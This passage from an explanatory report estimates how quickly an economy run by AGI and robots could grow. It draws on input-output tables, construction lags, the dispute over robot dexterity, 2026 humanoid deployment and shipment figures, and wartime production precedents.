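Construction and machinery together would make up more than a third of output. Machinery's share would be about 16 times today's, because machines are both the main product and the main tool for making it. Robots would account for only 1.4% of output, so their price has to rise a lot before it matters. A tenfold rise does matter, because robots would then take up roughly a tenth of the economy.

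The United States could not grow this fast right away, because its present mix of industries has too many restaurants and too few machine shops. The Von Neumann rate describes an economy that has already shifted to a mix suited to fast growth.

### Do other countries give the same answer?

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with only 45 sectors. He excludes Ireland, where multinationals book profits that inflate measured output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. The growth rate for the other 16 averages 0.54 a year, which means doubling every 1.3 years. Germany is slowest, at 0.39, and France is fastest, at 0.68.

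So the fast result is not due to anything unusual about American industry. But Germany, which builds much of the world's factory equipment, comes out well behind New Zealand, at 0.64. That gap more likely reflects differences in how national statisticians value old equipment and buildings than a real difference in how fast German machines can make more machines. If so, any single country's figure could easily be off by a third. The figures also all come from the same method, so an error in it would affect every country. And the list omits China, the largest manufacturer.

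### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar made a simpler estimate of how long today's factories would take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which implies about two years. They treat this as the doubling time. If new factories started producing immediately, compounding would shorten it to about 17 months, before allowing for wear.

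They then lengthen the estimate because new factories often take more than a year to build and because the calculation leaves out human labour, which they put at roughly half the cost of making physical capital. They shorten it because automated factories could run at night and very capable AI managers might speed production up two to four times. They settle on a year or less. Binder's estimate doesn't include the speedup from AI managers, because it assumes no improvement in methods. Their estimate also covers only manufacturing. Power plants, roads and mines require a lot of capital too, and leaving out such an industry makes growth look faster than it would be, as the machine and energy example shows.

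Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would work three times the hours with twice the average worker's skill, and so produce six times as much, or $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider a five-month doubling time too fast for two reasons. First, a robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover the full cost of new factories, which could make the factory part of their cost ten times as high. Second, a five-month doubling would require building factories within weeks, which would be extremely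 expensive if anyone could do it at all. These corrections bring the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI planning and design might halve the cost of making a robot, which brings it back to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this method less weight than the other. It values a robot's work at today's wages, which would not last once hundreds of millions of robots were competing for the same jobs.

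Forethought's estimates of the initial doubling time are not entirely consistent. The estimate in the main text of its note is "on the order of a year", but the one in an appendix is "a few years". In Forethought's summary of the note for an online forum, physical infrastructure replicates itself about once a year. The appendix also includes evidence that world stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was strong, though these products drew on a much larger economy that was not doubling with them.

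Binder helped suggest the factory method, so the robot estimate is the more independent check on his result, though a cruder one. Together, the two estimates make it look unlikely that a fully automated economy would double in a month or take ten years, but they don't settle whether it would take nine months or three years.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

Input-output tables record dollars, while the growth of an automated economy depends on tonnes and kilowatt-hours. But a change in price doesn't affect the calculated growth rate, because it only changes the units, like switching from tonnes to pounds. If energy cost twice as much in the two-industry example, every entry involving energy would change, and energy's share of the value of output would rise from 10% to 18%. The growth rate would still be 0.55, because production would still use the same machines and energy.

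The dollar figures do cause errors when one sector sells different products at different prices. In the US tables, for example, iron ore shares a sector with gold and silver. A steel mill buys only the iron ore, but the calculation counts some gold-mining equipment as part of what the mill needs.

The value of the capital itself is a larger source of doubt. BEA reports the value of equipment and structures after depreciation. A ten-year-old press may be counted at half its original price and still stamp as many panels as it did when new. Building new presses with the same output would then take twice the dollar value shown in the accounts. Binder points out that much of measured depreciation reflects obsolescence rather than physical wear, which would make his allowance for replacement too large. It would also make his capital figures too small. In the one-product economy, suppose the $0.75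 of equipment had cost $1.25 new and still worked perfectly. Growth would then be at most 0.50 / 1.25, or 0.4 a year, instead of 0.6, even with nothing to replace. Equipment loses some productive capacity with age, so the true correction is probably smaller, but it could still lengthen the doubling time by several months.

### Scarce parts inside broad sectors

Even 398 sectors are coarse for an economy with millions of products, and grouping products can raise or lower the estimated growth rate. For the United States, the 45-sector OECD tables give a growth rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the more detailed tables. Binder attributes the gap to averaging, since broad sectors mix industries that an automated economy would need with slower-growing ones that it could leave small. If so, finer tables would raise the rate further. But the two calculations also use different capital data,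 which may explain part of the gap.

Grouping production into broad sectors can also hide a shortage of a single part that nobody can make quickly. One example is the precision reducer, a gearbox in a robot's joint that turns a motor's speed into force. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world's entire current output of reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, but tiny next to the human workforce. Binder's robot industry buys an average of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, so his results can't show a shortage of reducers.

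Such a shortage would delay the start of fast growth more than it would slow growth later. An economy with the right mix of industries would have more reducer factories. The Von Neumann rate falls only if a part needs unusually large amounts of capital, takes very long to make, or depends on something that machines can't reproduce. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged, since the work needs accuracy to the micrometre but no clean rooms. Advanced chips are a harder case, and averaging old and new kinds of chip into one semiconductor sector could easily hide the problem.

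Binder's headline result in *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes one simplification of this kind by using one average construction time for structures and another for everything else. He later tests this by giving each sector its own delay and gets 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 from the simpler version with nearly the same average delays. The extra detail made little difference in that case, though sector-level delays still don't account for a single slow product within a sector.

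### Production methods frozen in 2017

Binder calls the calculation conservative because it assumes that robots would work the way Americans did in 2017, using methods suited to human workers at human wages. He notes later in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a mining company's inputs include lunches for its staff, offices for its managers and trucks with cabs for their drivers. Robots need none of these. Better methods would speed up growth, possibly by a lot.

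But assuming fixed production methods can also lead to an overestimate of growth. Leontief's steel forecast was for only five years ahead, in an economy whose industries kept roughly the same proportions. Binder's calculation increases machinery's share of the economy 16-fold and assumes that each additional factory performs like the average one in 2017, with equally good sites, ports and water supplies. That assumption is reasonable for the average machine shop, which can be copied almost anywhere, but less so for a hydroelectric dam or a deep-water port.

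Trade raises a similar problem because Binder assumes a closed economy. Where the United States imports a product, he has to suppose that foreigners make it the way the corresponding American industry would. This probably makes little difference for cars, but American electronics firms often design products that factories in Asia build, so their accounts are a poor guide to the equipment those factories need.

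### Possible growth and likely growth

These are estimates of what is possible, and the accounts provide little evidence of how likely it is. A record of what steel mills bought in 2017 doesn't show whether robots will ever be able to run a steel mill, or whether a government would let them. The rates above are also maximums, because they assume that people consume nothing.

But the calculation does counter the common objection that, even with unlimited labour, machines take too long to make other machines for output to double within a year or two. Binder's economy would grow no faster than China did in 1984 only if its factories, mines and power plants needed roughly three to four times as much capital per unit of output as the US accounts record. The data are flawed, but probably not by that much. Anyone who expects slow growth after full automation therefore needs a reason the accounts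 don't cover, such as laws, long construction times, or owners who would rather consume than build.

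## Which physical work machines could take over

Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every job in heavy industry. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he asks whether engineers would know what machines to build for those jobs if AGI already existed to control them. He lists the occupations in the mix of industries that grows fastest. He uses O*NET, a US government database, to split each occupation into activities, and sorts the activities by what a machine would need in order to do them.

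| Kind of work | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Work that people could do remotely, or that nobody would need to do | about 53% |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and other machines | 6% |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% |
| Hands-on factory work | about 16% |
| Hands-on field work, such as construction | about 11% |
| Hands-on installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% |

More than half of the work can therefore be done without a physical body. This remote work is mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination, which AGI could do by definition. Hands-on work makes up 33%. These shares are rough, partly because the categories are Binder's own. He also weights each activity by the number of people who perform it, so one that fills ten minutes of a shift may count as much as one that fills most of the day.

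### Driving and inspecting

A crane or excavator operator supplies only perception and control signals. Binder would add sensors to the machine and let an AI system control it. Some driverless machinery is already in daily commercial use. Waymo's robotaxis run in more than ten US cities, mines use driverless haul trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar, and Built Robotics runs driverless excavators and pile-drivers on construction sites. All of these work only under limited conditions. Waymo, for example, has to map each new city and adapt its software before opening there.

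Inspection looks easier still. Fixed sensors could take most readings, and a drone or a four-legged robot could carry instruments to places the sensors don't cover.

### Factory work

Factories suit automation because engineers can design the building, the machines and the flow of parts together. About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to industry figures in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A typical robot is an arm that repeats a programmed motion in a fixed cell. It is stronger and more precise than a human arm, but setup costs several times as much as the robot itself, so companies use it only for tasks repeated many times with little variation. Binder expects AGI to remove most of the setup cost, because it could plan the motions itself and step in when something unusual happened. A process that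 ran correctly 99.9% of the time would then be good enough.

People still do the work that varies too much to program, such as picking loose parts out of a bin or packing soft goods. In many of these jobs, a specialised machine already does the skilled part. For instance, automatic screwdrivers detect a crossed thread from the change in torque, and ultrasonic welders splice wires. A person only feeds and positions the parts, and Binder thinks simple grippers could do that.

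The main exception is the wire harness, the bundle of cables that carries power and signals through a car. Machines cut, strip and splice the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because cables have no fixed shape and almost every harness is different. Laboratory robots are only beginning to route single wires into clamps. A market analyst writing in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* expects it to be at least eight more years before humanoid robots can assemble harnesses, weld or paint in car plants. Conventional robot arms already weld and paint cars, so harness assembly is the only one of those three jobs that machines can't yet fully do.

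### Construction

Builders already use machines for the heaviest steps. Excavators level the site, pumps deliver the concrete, and the steel frame arrives ready-made from a workshop. People still join pipes in trenches, tie reinforcing bars, and catch and bolt the steel beams that a crane lowers. Binder thinks robots could do these jobs too, because the pieces are large and the work is coarse. For example, he suggests replacing the basket of a boom lift with a pair of robot arms.

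Nobody sells a general construction robot of this kind. Binder thinks this is because no software has been good enough to run one, so the machine would have sat idle. That is plausible, but his evidence is weaker for construction than for factories. He acknowledges that he has not graded the tasks one by one, and construction is the largest sector in the fast-growing economy he describes.

### Installation and repair

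Breakdowns are irregular, and whoever repairs a machine has to work around whatever is next to it. AGI could diagnose the fault, but it is uncertain whether a robot could reach it and fix it. Binder thinks the hardest jobs are the ones people do by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or undoing a fastener deep inside a cabinet. Handling stiff cable is also difficult, as is pushing hard in an awkward position, because a person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free. A robot could get that support by clamping itself to a heavy weight.

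Owners can avoid many such repairs. Airlines and data centres already swap out failed modules and repair them on a bench. Factories can assemble and test whole power rooms before delivery, and engineers could design new plants with connectors that line up without anyone feeling for them. Binder guesses that if people had to automate everything today, a few percent of tasks would be impossible and a larger share would be awkward in workplaces laid out for human hands.

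Growth would reduce the problem of old equipment. After the number of plants had doubled three times, at most an eighth of them would date from before the build-out. But the old plants would have to make the first robots, so the problem would be worst at the beginning.

### The dispute over touch

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoid robots lack the sense of touch that skilled handwork requires. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, this takes her seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still feel forces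 in the rest of her hand and arm.

Brooks also doubts that robots could learn dexterity from more data alone. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had put the raw signals into a form based on human hearing, vision or language. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable method for recording touch and playing it back, and video of people's hands doesn't capture it. He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use. Brooks has an interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, but his account of touch draws on published physiology.

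Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one but thinks most work doesn't require one that does. If a robot can do a task while a person steers it remotely, with little or no sense of touch, its body is good enough for that task even if its software is not. A remote operator wearing a headset has used NEO, a home robot made by 1X, to load a dishwasher and fold laundry. Researchers have recorded people steering robots through many light household and tabletop tasks, usually with grippers much simpler than a hand. Few of the recordings involve tools or heavy force.

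Binder also cites people who have lost an arm but still farm, weld and do construction work using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes. The cable pulls on the user's shoulder, which gives some feedback, so the comparison slightly overstates what a robot without touch could do. Still, it shows that an intelligent operator can do a lot of industrial work with a very crude hand.

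Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Brooks disputes the claim that humanoids could step into any human job without changes to the workplace. When a reader of his essay mentioned a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch, Brooks answered that many people without arms live great lives but "can’t do factory jobs, without restructuring them". Binder proposes restructuring the jobs. Brooks's example of a task that requires touch, finding an object in a pocket he can't see into, closely resembles the blind repairs that Binder considers hardest. Brooks's case is therefore strong against a quick takeover of existing plants but much weaker against new plants designed for machines.

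Some details have changed since Brooks wrote in September 2025. He cited fifteen challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, as things any eight-year-old can do but robots cannot. Binder reports that within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set harder challenges, which no robot has completed. Brooks had also criticised the robot maker Figure for relying on video. Figure's software now receives input from fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. The added sensors are a start, but they do not give Figure a large record of human touch to train on.

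### Demonstrations in 2026

In September 2026 Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 software in which a robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never entered. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole task within a time limit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for the same system without pretraining on Figure's data about human behaviour.

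That gap is encouraging for Binder's argument, because conventional factory robots can't cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects. But Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. A 56% success rate is also far too low for a factory.

Robots' success rates in the laboratory depend heavily on the task. *RxBrain* (2026) reports success rates of 97% for setting a table, 95% for folding and storing glasses, and 68% for picking up trash, with 100 trials of each. In *World-to-Wrist* (2026), a robot completed 70% of its attempts at fine manipulation, compared with 42% for π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence.

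### Paid work in 2026

Robots in commercial use do much simpler jobs more reliably. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 humanoids load parts at 15 workstations with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps to reach that rate. Each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker needs about 15. If the success rate counts individual loads, each robot could still fail once or twice an hour, and someone would have to deal with it.

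Figure's robots worked at BMW's South Carolina plant for most of a year, placing more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Agility Robotics has run its Digit robot for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to a stock-market filing cited in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). About 33 full-time employees would work that many hours in a year. In 2025, Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million.

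The research firm IDC estimates that about 30% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into real jobs, up from 16% in 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). The rest went mainly to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. Sellers also cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in regular production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

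Larger deployments are still plans. The logistics company GXO could take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The British company Humanoid expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032 in factories owned by Schaeffler, a German parts supplier, with a first phase that includes moving boxes, according to TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026).

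By a rough estimate, a robot working at the pace of the ZhaoFeng robots would replace fewer than two workers, while Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces about four. Agility sells Digit for about $200,000. A robot at that price and the ZhaoFeng pace would cost roughly 17 times as much per unit of work as Binder assumes, well beyond the tenfold increase he tested. Mass production would presumably make such robots much cheaper, and AGI might make them faster, but neither has happened yet.

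### When people must still do part of the work

A weak link is a task that cannot be sped up and so limits the output of all the others. Suppose machines take over 19 of every 20 hours of work in heavy industry and people must still do the last one. Each unit of output then takes a twentieth of the human labour it did before, so the same workforce could support 20 times the output if all the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks. At Binder's central growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would take about five years to grow that much.

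Some freed workers would live in the wrong place or be unable to learn the work. Let *h* be the share of the work that still needs people and *m* the share of freed workers who can take it up. Labour then limits output to

1 + *m*(1 − *h*) / *h*

times its starting level.

| Work that still needs people | All freed workers can move | A quarter can | A tenth can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
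| 5% | 20 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 26 times | 11 times |

If people still had to do one task in twenty and only a tenth of freed workers could move, the economy would run short of labour in less than two years, before its output tripled. The table counts only people who already work in heavy industry. Office and shop workers could join them, with AI systems guiding them through unfamiliar jobs. Pay for the remaining tasks would rise steeply, persuading more people to move. But someone would still have to be on site to fix a broken conveyor at a remote mine.

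Growth would slow at that limit but would not have to stop. Once every available person is working, output can double only if each unit needs half as much human labour. To keep output doubling every 14 months, engineers would have to cut the human share from 5% to 2.5% in the first 14 months, to 1.25% in the next, and so on. Each cut would probably be harder than the last, because engineers would automate the easier tasks first.

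### Evidence from past automation

The best case that weak links matter in practice comes from two Stanford economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat output as a combination of many tasks, each of which either machines or people can do. Leaving out some terms, their formula is

*Y* = ( ∫ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ) d*i* )^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

where *Yᵢ* is the output of task *i*, and σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output of 95% of the tasks gives only finite output overall. The table above corresponds to σ = 0, where every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If σ were 0.5, unlimited machine output of 95% of tasks would raise the ceiling from 20 times to 400 times, provided all workers moved to the rest. Fixed proportions seem closer to the truth for most machinery, since a car without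 its wire harness won't run however good its other parts are.

Jones and Tonetti apply this framework to the US economy since 1950. They find that machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than workers and all other sources of productivity combined. They also calculate that if machines had improved at that speed but never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, almost none of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have happened. Better machines raised productivity mainly because producers kept using them for tasks that people had been doing.

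Jones and Tonetti simulate the future of an economy that keeps automating work, including research. Growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years. By 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate, and by 2060 it is 19% higher. In one scenario machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, in another people always keep a few tasks, and a third falls in between. Output is much the same in all three for the first 75 years.

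They describe the paper as very preliminary and warn that the numbers will change. They estimated what share of tasks machines had taken over at different dates by asking ChatGPT, and they call this the key weak link in their results.

The simulation is also a poor guide to what would happen after AGI. It extrapolates from decades in which producers automated tasks one by one as machines slowly improved, but AGI might let them automate most remote work and much physical work within a few years. Because the simulation covers the whole economy, jobs such as nursing lower its growth rate, even though building machines doesn't require them. It also lets inventors find better ways to do a task but never eliminate it, whereas building a plant from replaceable modules eliminates many repairs.

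The historical finding applies to an automated economy much better than the forecast does. Faster or cheaper robots would not keep such an economy growing for long if they could do only the tasks machines already did. If Binder is right that a few percent of tasks would still need people, and most freed workers could do them, labour would not become scarce again until output had grown at least tenfold. Shortages could come much earlier in trades such as maintenance, where workers would have to be on site and would need skill as well as instructions.

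## Building factories and manufacturing robots

Construction lag, the time between committing materials to a plant and getting output from it, limits how fast an economy can grow, however good its robots are. Even robots that could do every job in a steel mill could not make steel there until the mill was built, and the steel, concrete and equipment in it would produce nothing in the meantime. The robots also have to be made in factories, which depend on a few parts that the world makes in small numbers.

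### From permit to full output

A company that wants a new factory first needs a design, a site and permission to build. Contractors level the ground, pour the foundations, and put up the frame, walls and roof. They bring in power and water and install the production line. Engineers then test the machines, first individually and then together, in a stage called commissioning. The plant then makes trial products, and output rises to its full rate as staff find and fix faults.

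Some of this time would disappear if machines did the work. AI systems could finish the drawings in days, and robot crews could build around the clock. Workshops could make whole sections of the building and its pipework in advance, so crews on site would only have to join them.

Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction that extra workers can't speed up. Engineers usually rate it by its strength after 28 days, and it reaches about two-thirds of that strength in the first week. Builders can avoid much of the wait by using fast-hardening mixes, casting beams off site, or working on another part of the site, so curing typically delays a project by weeks rather than months. A new furnace lining also has to dry and warm up slowly, because trapped steam would crack it.

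Commissioning is probably the bigger obstacle. Many faults appear only when the whole line runs at speed, and engineers often have to fix one before the next shows up. An exact copy of a plant that already works should have fewer unexpected faults. Binder assumes that AGI could cut commissioning times to about a third, which nobody can test yet.

Governments could in principle cut the wait for permits to almost nothing, since no physical process sets a minimum. But under the US Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year to rule on a complete application for a plant that would be a major new source of pollution, and the owner can't start building until they do.

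| Project | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in China, fastest cases | Building and production line | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usual case | Building and production line | 10–12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | Building and production line | 2 years or more |
| US manufacturing projects of $10 million or more | Start to completion of construction | 17.9 months on average |
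| Ford's Louisville plant | Conversion from petrol to electric cars | 8–10 months |
| Tesla's Shanghai plant | Groundbreaking to trial production | 8 months |

Most of these figures come from Denain and Rivière's study of robot production for Epoch AI. The average for American projects comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, covers projects completed in 2021 and 2022, and excludes the wait for permits. Those projects cost only $48.5 million on average, so factories costing billions probably take longer.

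The 168 days often quoted for Tesla's Shanghai plant are Tesla's own count of working days spent on construction, while the eight months are calendar time from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Neither figure includes the time taken to reach full output, and the first ordinary customers received their cars a year after groundbreaking. Tesla's plant at Grünheide, near Berlin, took much longer. The company started building in 2020 under provisional permits, received final environmental approval in March 2022, and delivered its first cars later that month.

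Using an existing building can save a lot of time. xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to build Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips, inside a disused appliance factory. It brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and environmental groups objected that it ran many of them without air-quality permits. Builders can reuse factories only while there are empty ones, and an economy that doubled every year would soon have to build nearly everything from the ground up.

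### What a delay costs

The formula *g* = *sA* − *d* assumes that new equipment starts producing immediately. To add a delay, suppose that one unit of working capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, that owners reinvest everything, and that nothing wears out. Each new plant takes *L* years to finish. The plants that open today therefore contain the output of *L* years ago, when the economy had less capital:

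d*K*/d*t* = *aK*(*t* − *L*)

If capital grows steadily at the rate *g*, then *L* years ago it was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gL*). Dividing both sides by today's capital gives

*g* = *a* · exp(−*gL*)

Because *g* appears on both sides, this is easiest to solve by trial. With *a* = 1 and a lag of half a year, *g* = 0.70 works, since exp(−0.35) is also 0.70. The economy then doubles in 12 months, compared with 8 months if plants opened instantly. A two-year lag raises the doubling time to 20 months.

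| New capital per unit of capital each year (*a*) | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 20 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |

A two-year lag less than doubles the doubling time when *a* is 0.5, but makes it five times as long when *a* is 4. The lag matters more in a fast-growing economy because the economy grows more while each plant is being built. With *a* = 1 and a two-year lag, the plants opening today were built from the output of two years ago, when the economy was 43% of its present size. For every 100 units of capital in use, another 135 are in unfinished plants.

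By the same formula, doubling every *T* years requires capital to be 2^(*L*/*T*) times as productive as it would need to be with no lag. If plants take two years to build, this multiple is two for doubling every two years, four for doubling every year, and sixteen for doubling every six months. As growth gets faster, more productive machines therefore help less, and faster construction becomes the main way to speed up growth.

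These figures somewhat overstate how much slow projects delay growth, because builders don't commit all their materials on the first day. If they spent evenly over two years, an economy with *a* = 1 would double in about 14 months instead of 20. Queues also matter less than they seem to. Binder notes that a power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one because manufacturers have so many orders. More transformer factories would shorten that wait.

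Waiting for a permit before construction delays a plant but ties up no capital. Owners who expected growth could apply years ahead, so slow permits would delay the boom but wouldn't necessarily slow it once it began. To sustain that growth, however, the permit office would have to approve twice as many plants a year each time the economy doubled. If it could approve only a fixed number a year, the economy would add the same capacity every year and growth would stop compounding.

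Binder assumes that robots build quickly and face no regulatory delay, so construction delays lower growth in his headline estimate only from 0.70 to 0.59 a year. By the simple formula, an average lag of one year across all capital would cut growth to about 0.45, and a two-year lag would cut it to 0.35, a doubling every two years. So if automated builders were no faster than Western contractors are now, growth would be much slower than Binder estimates but still more than twice as fast as in China's best year.

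### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025, and how quickly output of each kind had been doubling since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
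| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If all these trends continued until 2031, the world would be making about 75 million humanoids a year. The paper describes this as unlikely, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and because most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or publicity. It treats the trend for quadrupeds as more reliable, because customers use them for inspection and security work. Chinese makers now charge over 90% less for quadrupeds than Boston Dynamics, the American pioneer, and sell basic models for about $1,600.

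Industrial arms are an example of how slowly a mature robot market can grow. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11% from 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 59% of them, while installations fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies a doubling time of nearly ten years. Installations in 2024 were about 2% below the 2022 record, according to the federation's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Manufacturers could presumably make more arms if factories wanted them, so this growth rate is weak evidence of how fast output could rise if robots suddenly became far more useful.

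Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* counts about 7,000 in 2025, less than half of Denain and Rivière's figure. It includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial or professional use, so it excludes the Chinese company Unitree's best-selling model, the G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites a count of 14,400 from Chinese producers alone, roughly 80% of the world total.

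Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 vary almost as much. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two worldwide counts, 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from its competitor Counterpoint. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. By Counterpoint's count, shipments were nearly four times those of a year earlier, which matches the six-month doubling time.

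Growth may have slowed a little since then. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that just over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. Compared with the average quarter in the first half, the third-quarter figure implies that shipments were doubling about every eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, but Denain and Rivière had expected the doubling time to lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027. Most of the increase came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

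Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Bank of America expects 90,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030 (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). Based on Counterpoint's count, reaching 90,000 would take 52,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, more than three times the number in the third.

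Individual companies have scaled up quickly. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Its rival AgiBot reported a total of 20,000 by September. Figure says its factory went from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. That is a doubling every 26 days, but a new production line starts from almost nothing, so its output can't keep growing that fast for long.

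### How production grows in an emergency

If robots could suddenly do most manual work, demand for them would be far higher than it is now. Denain and Rivière look for precedents in wars, which have forced manufacturers to quickly increase output of complicated goods. For each case, they compare how much production multiplied each year before and after demand surged.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
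|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

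Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. Such a shock would raise that to between three- and fivefold, which they estimate is a doubling every five to eight months. Output of drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

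The range leaves out both the highest and the lowest speed-up in the table. The figure for drones, 32% growth a year, seems far too low for a product that, according to the study, went from being made in small workshops to output of more than two million a year. Perhaps the figure covers drones of every kind.

A bigger uncertainty is whether war is a good comparison. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any of these weapons did. But wartime governments could force whole industries to switch to making weapons, as the United States did in 1942. Even with government money and wartime urgency, American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a large industry.

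### Factory space and workers

Denain and Rivière look for what might hold up production by working backwards from a target of 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 figure. They start with RoboFab, Agility's factory in the United States, which has 70,000 square feet of floor and a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that capacity, or 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they equate to about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

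This calculation relies on a plan that Agility is far from fulfilling, since RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. The resemblance to car plants makes the calculation more believable, especially as a humanoid is much smaller than a car.

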